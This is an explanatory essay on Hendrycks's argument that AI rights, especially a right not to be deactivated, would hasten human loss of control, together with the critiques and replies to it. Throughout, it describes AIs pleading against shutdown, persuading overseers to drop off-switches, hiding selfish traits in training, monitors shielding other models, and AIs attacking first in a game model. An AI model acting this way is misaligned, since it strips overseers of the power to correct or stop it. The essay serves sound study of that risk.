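# Hendrycks's argument that granting AIs rights would speed human loss of control

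## What did Hendrycks argue in 2023?

In March 2023 Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher and director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, posted a paper called *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which he revised that July. Using a broad notion of evolution, Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between states will decide which AI systems spread, that these systems will often be bad for people, and that humanity could lose control of its future as a result. A much smaller part of the argument concerns rights. People may grow attached to AIs, or come to believe that AIs have moral claims on them, and governments may then make it illegal to switch some AIs off. Hendrycks thinks people would then lose a tool they need, and he advises against giving AIs rights "for the next several decades".

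Hendrycks wrote for a wide audience in what he calls a simplified style, and much of the paper consists of stories and animal examples. He mentions rights for AIs in only three places, for a few sentences each time. A fourth passage, on AI companions, contains the part of the argument about attachment. He never lays out the argument from beginning to end, so anyone who wants to test it must first assemble it from these passages.

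Legal rights for AIs differ from AI welfare. A legal right is a protection or power that the law gives to the AI itself, such as a right not to be deactivated. AI welfare is how well or badly things go for an AI, if things can go well or badly for it at all. A company could look after its models' welfare by no longer running them through conversations that seem to distress them, even if the models had no legal rights. The law could also give AIs rights without any concern for their welfare. For example, it could let an AI own property whether or not the AI can suffer. Filan (2026) interviewed Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, about letting AIs own property in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*.

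### How selection applies to software

Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Natural selection occurs in any population where individuals differ (variation), later individuals resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness). None of the conditions involves genes or reproduction, so Hendrycks also applies them to scientific theories, languages, car designs and web browsers. Microsoft, for example, ended Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even through a rival's browser.

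Hendrycks argued that AIs easily meet the conditions. They vary because armies, companies and private users want different things and adapt their systems accordingly. Developers retain traits from earlier AIs by building new models on old ones and imitating competitors. Even developers who train a model from scratch reuse architectures and datasets that worked before. AIs also differ in fitness, meaning how much people keep, copy or imitate a design compared with others, because some sell better and attract more imitators.

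For the formal backing Hendrycks points to the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. He does not write it out. In a standard form it reads:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w · Δz) / W

Here z is the trait, w is an individual's fitness, W is the average fitness, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its successors. The first term measures selection: if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors, the covariance is positive and the average rises. The second term measures accidental or deliberate change between an individual and its successors. Suppose z is how hard an AI is to switch off. The first term raises the average if people tend to keep the AIs that are harder to switch off, but the second lowers it if developers make each new version easier to switch off. In his appendix,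 Hendrycks states the conditions more carefully and requires that variation persist "without developmental bias", which roughly means that successors are not systematically changed in this way. That is a substantial assumption about products that engineers deliberately redesign.

Hendrycks's most important example for rights compares two AIs, one simple to deactivate and the other so tightly bound into daily operations that deactivating it is a nuisance. People are more likely to deactivate the first, so the second is more likely to survive. Some invented numbers show how fast this could happen without anyone planning it. Suppose the two designs start out equally common, and each year people retire 20% of the easy-to-deactivate copies and 5% of the hard ones, with no other difference between them. The hard-to-deactivate design would make up 54% of the remaining copies after one year and about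 85% after ten. But if buyers dislike a product they can't get rid of and buy less of it, the easy-to-deactivate design could become more common instead.

Traits of this kind fall under what Hendrycks calls selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. He compares this to male lions killing cubs fathered by rivals. Lions don't understand genetics, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear from the population. An AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is selfish under this definition, even if it doesn't know what a human is.

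Hendrycks expects selfish AIs to outcompete others mostly because they have more options. An AI with the rule "never break the law" does worse in some situations than one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", and a company under pressure from rivals will notice the better results before it notices how the AI got them. He doubts that the forces that make humans and other animals cooperate would protect people from such AIs. Reciprocity works while humans have something to offer in return, which he expects to stop once AIs far surpass them. Kinship would lead AIs to favor other AIs, since they are more closely related to each other than to humans. He is more hopeful about well-designed training incentives, an artificial conscience inside the system, and institutions that restrain dangerous AIs, though he thinks competition would weaken all of them.

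Hendrycks treats selection among AIs as certain but its strength as uncertain. He argues that the pressure will be intense if AIs adapt fast, if there are many different ones, and if economic or military competition is fierce. He answers the objection that people choosing among products is not natural selection by saying that competition dictates most of those choices. In the paper's summary of its argument, he writes that evolutionary forces "could" give the most influential AIs selfish tendencies. In course slides with the same title, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2024) says outright that advanced AIs "will be selfish".

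### Where rights come in

Hendrycks first mentions rights early in the paper, in a story about a future he labels speculative and "far from certain". In it, companies hand AIs more and more work and gradually stop checking it. Some AIs persuade their overseers that an easy off-switch makes them less reliable. Others become part of power grids, financial systems or users' personal lives. Some "take on human traits to appeal to our compassion", which could lead governments to grant them rights, "like the right not to be 'killed' or deactivated". AIs then take over the development of new AIs, and people lose their influence over the next generation as well. Rights are one of several obstacles to shutting AIs down in this story, and it would end badly even without them.

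Hendrycks's passage on AI companions concerns emotional attachment but doesn't discuss rights. He describes Xiaoice, a Chinese service that works as a digital girlfriend for single men, and predicts that people who depend on AIs for their social and emotional needs will resist deactivating them even when the AIs are becoming dangerous in other ways. Such users may simply not want to lose the chatbot, even if they don't believe it feels anything. The evidence Hendrycks cites here is about loneliness, including a meta-analysis of 345 studies which found that loneliness among young adults rose between 1976 and 2019. This is a reason to expect demand for companions, but it is little evidence of whether their users would resist a shutdown.

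Hendrycks makes the argument most directly in the appendix, in a list of examples of selfish behaviour. He writes that some individuals will be more likely to preserve, protect or grant rights to AIs that behave as if they were sentient, for instance by uttering "ouch!" or "please don't turn me off!", "whether or not they are actually sentient". Individuals cannot grant legal rights, so he must mean something looser here, such as treating an AI as though it had them. He adds that people will also form emotional connections with AIs that are charming or funny, or that imitate a dead relative, and will be outraged at suggestions to destroy them. The same list includes AI managers that lay off thousands of workers and AIs that help people build more capable but less interpretable successors. All of these examples affect human control, and none requires an AI that schemes.

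In the conclusion, Hendrycks makes three policy suggestions: support research on AI safety, hold off on giving AIs rights, and get companies and countries to cooperate so that competition eases. On rights, he says governments should avoid granting them to AIs for the next several decades, and developers should avoid building AIs that can suffer or would be worthy of rights. He gives his reason in half a sentence, writing that humanity would probably enter "a no-win situation" by "prematurely circumscribing limitations on our ability to influence their fitness".

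The wording is garbled, but the sense is fairly clear, especially next to his first suggestion, where he hopes that safety techniques will help people "cull unsafe AI agents". Culling means choosing which AIs to deactivate, and a right not to be deactivated forbids that. He does not explain why the situation is no-win. A natural reading is that a society that had granted such rights and then found the AIs dangerous would have to either leave them running or violate rights it had recognised.

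### The argument put together

The following is a reconstruction. Hendrycks does not number these steps, and some of them he only implies.

1. AI designs differ, new designs resemble earlier ones, and people keep and copy some designs more than others.
2. Under those conditions, traits that lead people to keep and copy a design tend to become more common, including traits that are bad for people.
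3. People keep an AI longer if they are reluctant to switch it off.
4. Apparent feelings, charm and companionship make people reluctant.
5. So AIs with these features will tend to become more common, whether or not they feel anything.
6. Some people will then call for AI rights, and some governments may grant a right not to be deactivated.
7. Such a right stops people from removing AIs that turn out to be dangerous.
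8. If people cannot remove dangerous AIs, competition will go on spreading selfish ones, and humans will lose control sooner.
9. Developers can avoid wronging AIs in the meantime by not building any that can suffer or that deserve rights.

Conclusion: governments should not give AIs rights for the next several decades, and developers should not build AIs that would deserve them.

Hendrycks argues at length for the first two steps, states the next two outright, and presents the granting of rights only as a possibility. The word "sooner" is the least secure part, because he never compares a world with AI rights to one without them, and in his own story automation and dependence cause most of the harm. The ninth step is also an addition. Hendrycks does not say how the two halves of his advice relate, but the second makes the first much easier to accept, because withholding rights wrongs no AI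 if nobody builds one that deserves them. If somebody does build one, by accident or because nobody can tell, withholding rights would wrong that AI, and Hendrycks does not say what people would owe it.

In the reconstruction, attachment makes people unwilling to switch an AI off, and a legal right makes it unlawful to do so. Either can happen without the other. A lonely user can cling to a chatbot that has no legal standing, and a legislature might grant AIs rights on economic grounds rather than out of sympathy (one question in the interview by Filan is whether property rights would give AIs an incentive to be aligned). The remedies also differ. Developers can reduce attachment by not building systems that plead for their lives, but only lawmakers can decline to pass a law. Attachment also restrains only the people who feel it, whereas a statute would bind even an operator who felt nothing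 for the AI and had good reason to think it dangerous.

Hendrycks's advice covers AI rights in general, but his reason applies only to rights that limit people's power to delete, modify or replace AIs. The only right he names is the right not to be deactivated. Neither a law against gratuitous cruelty to AIs nor a right to own property would stop people from deactivating them. An AI with money could gain influence in other ways, though, and Hendrycks lists acquiring resources among the traits that could help an AI spread. He does not distinguish between rights by how much they would reduce human control.

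Hendrycks objects to granting AIs rights prematurely, but he writes that people might someday "share society with AIs equitably". He does not explain how he arrived at a wait of several decades, or what would have to change before it could end. His argument does not depend on a theory of consciousness, because an AI could win protection by the same behaviour whether it suffers or feels nothing, and people would find it harder to remove in either case. Elsewhere in the paper, he argues that unchecked evolution would be bad for AIs too, since it could lock them into endless conflict in which they might suffer.

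### The claim in his other writing of 2023

At the end of May 2023, TIME published a short version of the evolutionary argument for general readers. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks (2023) again uses Lewontin's conditions and warns of selfish behaviour. He also repeats the point that "we will select against AIs that are easy to turn off". The obstacles he gives to switching an AI off are practical, such as a hostile state controlling it or an electricity grid depending on it. He mentions neither rights nor emotional attachment, so the main argument evidently stands without the part about rights.

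The claim returns at greater length in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which sorts the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and rogue AIs, and discusses rights under three of the four. The chapter on malicious use says that some well-intentioned people who have formed bonds with chatbots will want the chatbots to have rights "or become autonomous". The chapter groups them with people who would release powerful AIs out of malice or ideology, because the effect could be the same.

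The chapter on races repeats the appendix passage about pleading and charming AIs almost word for word. It also states a point that the earlier paper left implicit, that AIs with rights may go on to change and spread "outside of human control". In a story in the same chapter, charming AIs become widely copied and harder to remove, some people become convinced that the cleverest AIs should have rights, and turning those AIs off is "no longer a viable option". When the AIs later begin to act harmfully, people can hardly deactivate them.

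In an appendix of common questions, Hendrycks and colleagues ask why people could not just shut dangerous AIs down. Part of their answer is that advocates could call the denial of rights a form of slavery, some jurisdictions might agree, and people may one day liken switching off an AI to murder. As evidence of momentum, they cite Saudi Arabia, which gave citizenship to the robot Sophia, and Japan, which gave a robot named Paro an entry in a household registry. These examples are thin because they show only that governments will make gestures of this kind. The authors report no case in which either status kept anyone from switching the robot off.

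The overview's policy advice is narrower than the paper's. Its lists of suggestions don't include a call for governments to withhold rights from AIs, but it keeps the advice to developers. In its ideal scenario, researchers understand the inner workings of AI systems well enough to avoid building any that deserve "moral consideration or rights". Hendrycks and colleagues also propose an international off-switch that would let the United States, Britain, China and other countries quickly deactivate AI systems around the world. If even one of those countries granted AIs a right not to be deactivated, that right would interfere with the plan.

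## Would selection favour AIs that win sympathy, and do people respond as predicted?

If Hendrycks is right, AIs that make people reluctant to switch them off should become more common, and some of those people should eventually win legal protection for the AIs. How far this trait spreads depends heavily on what developers do about it.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose one AI in ten pleads not to be shut down. In each generation, people retire 50% of the AIs that don't plead but only 25% of those that do, because some owners relent. They then copy the survivors until the population is back to its old size. The ratio of pleading to non-pleading AIs therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation (75% survival against 50%). If a law forbids people to retire pleading AIs, the ratio doubles each generation.

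| Generation | Share that pleads, no legal right | Share that pleads, right not to be retired |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 18% |
| 2 | 20% | 31% |
| 3 | 27% | 47% |
| 4 | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 46% | 78% |
| 6 | 56% | 88% |

Pleaders become a majority in the sixth generation without the law and in the fourth with it. The law speeds up the trait's spread, but the trait would have become dominant anyway.

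Now suppose that in each generation developers retrain a fraction m of the surviving pleaders so that they stop pleading. This retraining enters the second term of the Price equation and offsets the first. While pleaders are rare, their odds change by a factor of 1.5(1 − m), so the trait spreads only if m is below one third. Even then, pleaders no longer take over completely. With these numbers their share settles at 1 − 3m, which is 40% if developers retrain a fifth of them each generation.

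A legal right changes this result too. If the law forbids retiring pleaders but allows retraining them, the trait spreads whenever m is below one half. With m at 0.4, pleading would die out without this law but settle at 20% of the population under it. If the law also forbids retraining, m is zero and nothing limits the trait's spread. A ban on retraining therefore matters more than a ban on deactivation for a developer that would otherwise retrain most of its pleading AIs. Hendrycks's worry about losing influence over AIs' fitness applies to both bans.

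### Are AIs more like dogs or wolves?

The main theoretical objection to Hendrycks is, in effect, that m is high. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. They borrow a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, variation is undirected, changes are mostly small, offspring inherit only from their parents, and nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. AI engineers, by contrast, make large, deliberate changes, companies copy features from their rivals, and people decide which systems to release.

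Boudry and Friederich think the last difference matters most. Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that standard current AIs are domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. Under domestication, the traits that breeders want spread. Many dogs are meek because people killed, or at least did not breed, the ones that attacked them. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the minimal definition to establish that AIs undergo natural selection, then predicts the selfishness that they expect only from blind selection.

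Boudry (2025) applies the point to chatbots in *The Selfish Machine*, a version for general readers. When a chatbot does something alarming, such as encouraging suicide, its developer hurries to update the model to stop the behaviour. Boudry thinks developers should aim for AIs without any hint of an instinct for self-preservation. But he admits that breeding is imperfect, since dogs still bite and cattle still fight for their lives at the slaughterhouse after thousands of years of domestication.

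Hendrycks had already answered an objection of this kind in 2023 by arguing that competition dictates most of what people select. In the paper's appendix, he explains that removing a selfish trait may make a developer's product less competitive, and that other developers may keep building the more competitive one. He adds that an AI that understands its situation may hide the trait during training, and that once people depend on a system, it may be too late to select at all. He compares this to trying to shut down the internet and design a more secure one from scratch. In the example's terms, competition and dependence both lower m.

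Boudry and Friederich reply that fierce competition can also make products safer. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. They concede that AI has a far wider range of uses than aircraft and that engineers understand its workings less well, but they argue that farmers bred plants and animals for centuries without knowing about DNA, and their selection was still not blind. They also object that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how it became selfish.

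That last objection is a good one against the claim that selfishness would gradually evolve, but it is weaker against the claim that AIs would plead for themselves. Language models learn from text in which people express pain and beg for their lives, so a model could pick up the behaviour without any earlier selection for it. The airline comparison also depends on customers punishing the bad trait, as they punish crashes. A firm that uses AI to process invoices would probably be annoyed if the software begged not to be shut off, but someone who pays for an AI companion might like it.

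The comparison with dogs is also much better evidence about aggression than about charm. Boudry and Friederich say one could describe cocker spaniel genes as manipulating breeders by making the dogs irresistibly cute, but they call such talk gratuitous because there is nothing mysterious about people breeding dogs they find cute. Hendrycks's argument doesn't require anything mysterious, though. If people copy appealing AIs because they like them, and then don't want to get rid of them, domestication itself has spread a trait that makes shutdown harder. Domestication leaves the breeder with the power to stop, so the important question is whether attachment, or a law that follows from it, would take that power away.

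Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be dangerous if they "went feral", that is, copied themselves and competed without human supervision. In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in the journal PNAS that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. According to their abstract, where human control erodes, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. They propose restricting which AIs can replicate.

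Boudry responded in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He notes that Müller and colleagues, much as he and Friederich did, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. He thinks AI is further from an ecosystem scenario than Müller and colleagues suggest. A legal right could move AIs closer to one if it stopped people from deciding which AIs to keep and copy. Hendrycks's advice about rights is therefore easier to defend than his general forecast, because even someone who thinks AIs are safely domesticated has a reason to keep control of their reproduction.

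### Attachment to GPT-4o

The best evidence on attachment comes from ChatGPT users. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many people found warmer. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring the model back. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* reports that Altman also admitted that suddenly withdrawing a model people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

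Lai (2026) studied posts from the protest, which used the hashtag #Keep4o. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that about 27% of the posts contained signs of a relationship with the model. Some users had given it names such as "Rui" or "Hugh". About 13% of the posts mentioned practical dependence, and most of these came from people who had built GPT-4o into their work and found GPT-5 colder and less creative. Because the sample consists of posts from a protest, these percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general. The posts do confirm that some people become attached as Hendrycks predicted, and that enough of them complained to change a large company's mind.

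The episode also bears on the dispute about m. OpenAI had replaced a warm model with one that some users found cold, and customers made it reverse the decision. Hendrycks would expect this, since a developer that removes an appealing trait may have to restore it to keep its customers. The trait here was warmth, though, and there is no sign that users rallied because GPT-4o had begged them to.

The protesters were largely defending their own rights as users, whereas Hendrycks worries about demands that the law protect AIs for their own sake. Lai found that OpenAI's removal of user choice was a major reason individual complaints became a collective, "rights-based protest", and concluded that companies should preserve users' agency when they change such systems.

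Some complaints about a product do turn into concern for the AI, though the example here is a single forum post. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, posted on a Google developer forum about the planned retirement of another model, says that the #Keep4o movement made a written submission to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The post lists AI welfare, alongside users' trust and access, among the things that abrupt retirements affect.

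In early 2026 OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o. It wrote in *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now gave people more control over how ChatGPT feels to use. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users planned demonstrations outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, but this time OpenAI still removed the model from ChatGPT, on 13 February. Developers could still reach it through OpenAI's programming interface.

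The protests had kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months. Its warmth may last longer, since OpenAI promised further improvements to the personality of its newer models, and Hendrycks counts such imitation as part of a design's fitness. The case also shows a weakness in the worked example. Owners in the example decide about their AIs one at a time, but OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from every ChatGPT user at once. Attachment is therefore less of an obstacle than the example suggests, at least while a developer controls the model and risks losing only a few angry customers.

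GPT-4o is only a mild analogy for the part of the argument in which attachment keeps an unsafe AI running. OpenAI did restore a model whose effects on some users worried its chief executive, Altman, who had expressed concern about people relying on AI for psychological support. The #keep4o community rejects descriptions of the model as "emotionally dangerous" and calls them a harmful stigma. Either way, OpenAI brought the model back as a commercial decision and could withdraw it whenever it liked. There is no known case in which attachment kept an AI running after its operator had judged it too dangerous and tried to shut it down.

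### Does sympathy become law?

Surveys suggest that the public takes the possibility of sentient AI seriously. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked AI researchers and members of the US public when AI systems might have subjective experience. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports that the median estimate in both groups was a 50% chance by 2050. But people who expect sentient AI may not want it to have rights, and even those who support rights in a survey may not resist a particular shutdown.

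Caviola and Saad put the question about rights to experts. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people from AI research, philosophy, forecasting and related fields about "digital minds", which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts had to assume that somebody builds the first one by 2040, using machine learning, and then to describe public opinion ten years later. About 50 of them answered these questions. Their median forecasts were:

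- 60% of citizens will believe that digital minds exist
- 50% will think digital minds should have basic protection from harm
- 30% will think they should also have civil rights, such as owning themselves

Only a tenth of the experts expected a majority of citizens to favour civil rights for digital minds. A right not to be deactivated could count as either protection from harm or a civil right, and its political prospects would depend heavily on which. The experts' median estimate was a 37.5% chance that the rights of digital minds would be among the five most contentious issues in US politics by then, but their answers varied widely.

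These forecasts are only loosely relevant to Hendrycks's claim because they assume that some AIs are conscious, whereas he argues that AIs could win protection without being conscious. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. Some of the experts' reasons are more useful than their forecasts. Like Hendrycks, several thought that people who form close relationships with AIs might campaign for their rights. Others pointed out that people who profit from AIs would have an economic reason to deny them rights, and that many people condemn the treatment of farm animals but keep buying the products.

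The survey also asked what share of AIs designed for social interaction will falsely and systematically claim to have experiences. The median answer was 14%, and even a small share could mean a very large number of such AIs. Some experts noted that companies currently train models not to claim feelings, partly to avoid a backlash. This training amounts to a high m for pleading. Others expected some customers to prefer companions that seem conscious, which would give companies a reason to train models to make such claims.

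US legislation has so far gone the opposite way from what Hendrycks feared. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola, AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AIs legal personhood, declare that they are not conscious, or do something similar. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. North Dakota's became law in April 2023 (*US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, Bloomberg Law, 2023), a month after Hendrycks posted his paper. Wisconsin's AB 959 would have declared that AIs are not sentient and barred them from marrying or holding any other legal rights or responsibilities.

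Few of these legislators seem to have been thinking about loss of control. Idaho's bill also covered animals and environmental entities, and Alexander and Caviola describe AI as almost an afterthought in it. Many sponsors of such bills give religious reasons. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a summary of a report on the bills, also lists child safety and the wish to hold humans responsible for harm as reasons. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that the states with these laws have also declared embryos to be people, which suggests that many of the votes reflected views about who counts as human.

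Attachment to AIs has helped prompt a bill against AI personhood in at least one state. Cody Maynard, who filed the bill in Oklahoma, cited stories of people trying to marry AI companions and said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Hendrycks's account leaves out this reaction. He expects bonds with AIs to create support for rights, but people without such bonds may find them disturbing and vote against AI rights.

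The bans are still weak evidence about the long run. AI Frontiers notes that they change little for now, because AIs had no legal rights to begin with. They mainly stop judges from recognising any. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* found almost no organised opposition to the bills, so the laws have not yet been tested against the kind of movement Hendrycks predicts. A later legislature could repeal the bans, or protect AIs without making them legal persons, much as it can punish cruelty to animals that have no standing in court. Hendrycks's argument also requires only that some governments grant a right not to be deactivated, which could matter if one of them had important AI systems on its territory.

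## What do defenders of AI welfare and AI rights reply?

Defenders of AI welfare and AI rights mostly answer a more general worry than Hendrycks's, that rights would make dangerous AIs harder to control. None of the writers below set out to rebut his evolutionary argument, so it isn't obvious how far their replies apply to it. Many people share the general worry without relying on a theory of evolution. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark, who all fear that AI rights would outlaw the off-switch people need if an AI becomes dangerous.

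### Protecting welfare without giving up control

Robert Long, a philosopher at the AI welfare research group Eleos, argues in *Understand, align, cooperate* that people need not choose between AI welfare and human safety, because many of the best measures protect both. Research into how models work could reveal dangerous plans as well as signs of distress. An AI that wants to do the work people give it has less reason to rebel and less to be unhappy about. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Long asks how a large population of miserable AI workers would come about and why it would last. He expects people to understand AI minds much better eventually. He adds that designers may be able to build AIs that enjoy their tasks, whereas evolution has largely fixed what animals need to flourish.

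*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that safety researchers should measure welfare-like states in language models for safety reasons, whether or not the models feel anything.

Hendrycks could accept all of these measures, since none of them gives an AI a legal right or removes anyone's ability to shut one down. They are a good answer to someone who cites his argument as a reason to ignore AI welfare, but they don't rebut his case against rights.

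Long also accepts that some of the conflicts between safety and welfare are real, and he examined them with Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025). According to *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), earlier work by Long and colleagues counts confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as apparent harms to an AI that has welfare, and all four are standard tools of oversight. Many safety tests also deceive the model about its situation. In *AI Welfare Risks*, Moret (2025) adds that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that shapes most current models, might also harm them. Safety and welfare conflict over shutdown and modification, the tools Hendrycks cares most about.

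The conflict could also involve AIs' sympathy for each other. Developers often use one model to monitor another, and a monitor that regarded shutdown as a harm might shield the model it was meant to watch. Hendrycks predicted that AIs would favour each other because they are closely related, and concern for each other's welfare would give them another reason to do so. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* notes that nobody has established a link between such concern and collusion in current models.

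### The case that rights would make peace pay

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think that withholding rights is itself dangerous. Both are affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they consider an AI that has somewhat different goals from its owner and can plan around what people will do. It has what they call moderate power, meaning that people can't reliably control it but it would run serious risks in a fight with them.

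The law today treats AIs as property. An owner whose AI shares only 40% of the owner's goals would want to retrain or replace it, since one that shared 80% would be worth much more. The AI can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack first. Threatening to punish it would do little to deter it, because it already expects people to switch it off.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". The table combines three versions of the game. Each cell gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

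| Who is hostile | No rights | Right against deletion | Contract, property and tort rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Only AIs | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Only humans | 0 / 5,000 | 1,500 / 3,500 | 0 / 5,000 |
| Neither | 3,000 / 3,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 | over 5,000 each |

Without AI rights, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, which here includes shutting AIs down or retraining them, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by holding off. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both kept the peace.

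The middle column covers a right not to be deleted or given new goals, which is similar to the only right Hendrycks names. Humans can still make the AIs work almost all the time, so being hostile means exploiting them. When humans are hostile, the right moves 1,500 of the payoff from humans to AIs. AIs now prefer obeying (1,500) to revolting (1,000), and humans prefer exploiting obedient AIs (3,500) to leaving them alone (3,000).

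Salib and Goldstein think this apparent success for the right is too fragile to rely on. The transfer has to exceed 1,000 to keep AIs obedient and leave humans with more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could do both. AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because humans would have to give something up to honour it. If AIs were growing stronger, humans would be tempted to attack while they still could.

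Salib and Goldstein therefore reject this right as a safety measure and add that granting it alone could make things worse. They fear that AIs would not trust people to honour it. Hendrycks has almost the opposite concern, that people would honour the right even after the AIs had become dangerous.

Some defenders propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a small contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power that it can use as it likes. In their model, each such trade gives each side 3 units of benefit, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 units available from an attack.

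Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. With their own numbers, this is true only for very patient players. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/d in total, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. That allows a discount of about 20% a year with one trade a day, but less than 1% a year with one trade a month. They describe their numbers as schematic, and real trade could be far more frequent and valuable. Still, peace depends on how the value of trade compares with what an AI could seize at once, which nobody knows.

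Even when the two sides can trade, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think that the higher payoff makes trade the more rational choice and that granting rights early would signal that humans intend to cooperate. They would grant these rights as soon as AIs can use them to their own benefit, which could be decades earlier than Hendrycks recommends.

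Some defenders of AI rights consider the objection that rights granted early might be impossible to revoke. They reply that people would unite against AIs after a frightening attack, and that overriding AI rights would be easier to justify if people had granted them for safety in the first place. This reply is strongest when there is a clear warning. In Hendrycks's scenario, AIs gain influence gradually as companies come to depend on them, and there may be no single event to unite people.

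The package of rights that Salib and Goldstein propose also restricts human control more than its name suggests. An AI that could sue people for destroying it would have some protection against deletion, and Salib and Goldstein say the right to sue overlaps heavily with welfare rights. But they would deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their activities private, and they would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence. The limit on copying partly addresses Hendrycks's concern about which AIs spread, but it would not stop companies from imitating AIs that had become rich.

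### When humans have little to offer

Hendrycks argues that reciprocity lasts only while humans have something to offer, which is a reason to doubt a peace based on trade. He notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, and AIs might likewise trade with each other and leave humans out. In Salib and Goldstein's game, a chance that humans will soon become useless makes future trade worth less, just as a high discount rate does.

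Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic idea of comparative advantage. They imagine Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour, and Betty, an accountant who would need a full hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing her own taxes would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, to keep its computer chips working on primes.

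Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument depends on certain conditions. The AI must be short of something that humans don't need, such as chips, so that it can pay people in energy or medicine. If it is short of energy, keeping people alive uses up what it wants most, and it would do better to seize the power supply and let them die. They also accept that their proposal fails if humans run out of comparative advantage, though they think this could take much longer than most people expect.

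Comparative advantage also explains why trading beats doing everything oneself, but not why it beats stealing. Alice hires Betty partly because she can't take over Betty's office and put something more useful in it. Salib and Goldstein explain why trading beats stealing by pointing to the resources a conflict would destroy. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and either side would have an even chance of winning, so each could expect 40% from fighting, and both would gain by splitting the 20% that war would destroy.

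The same arithmetic leaves humans with less if the AIs are more likely to win. Suppose the AIs have a 95% chance of winning a war that destroys only 5% of resources. Fighting is then worth about 90% of the total to the AIs and about 5% to humans. A peaceful deal is still possible, but humans could expect to keep less than a tenth of the total.

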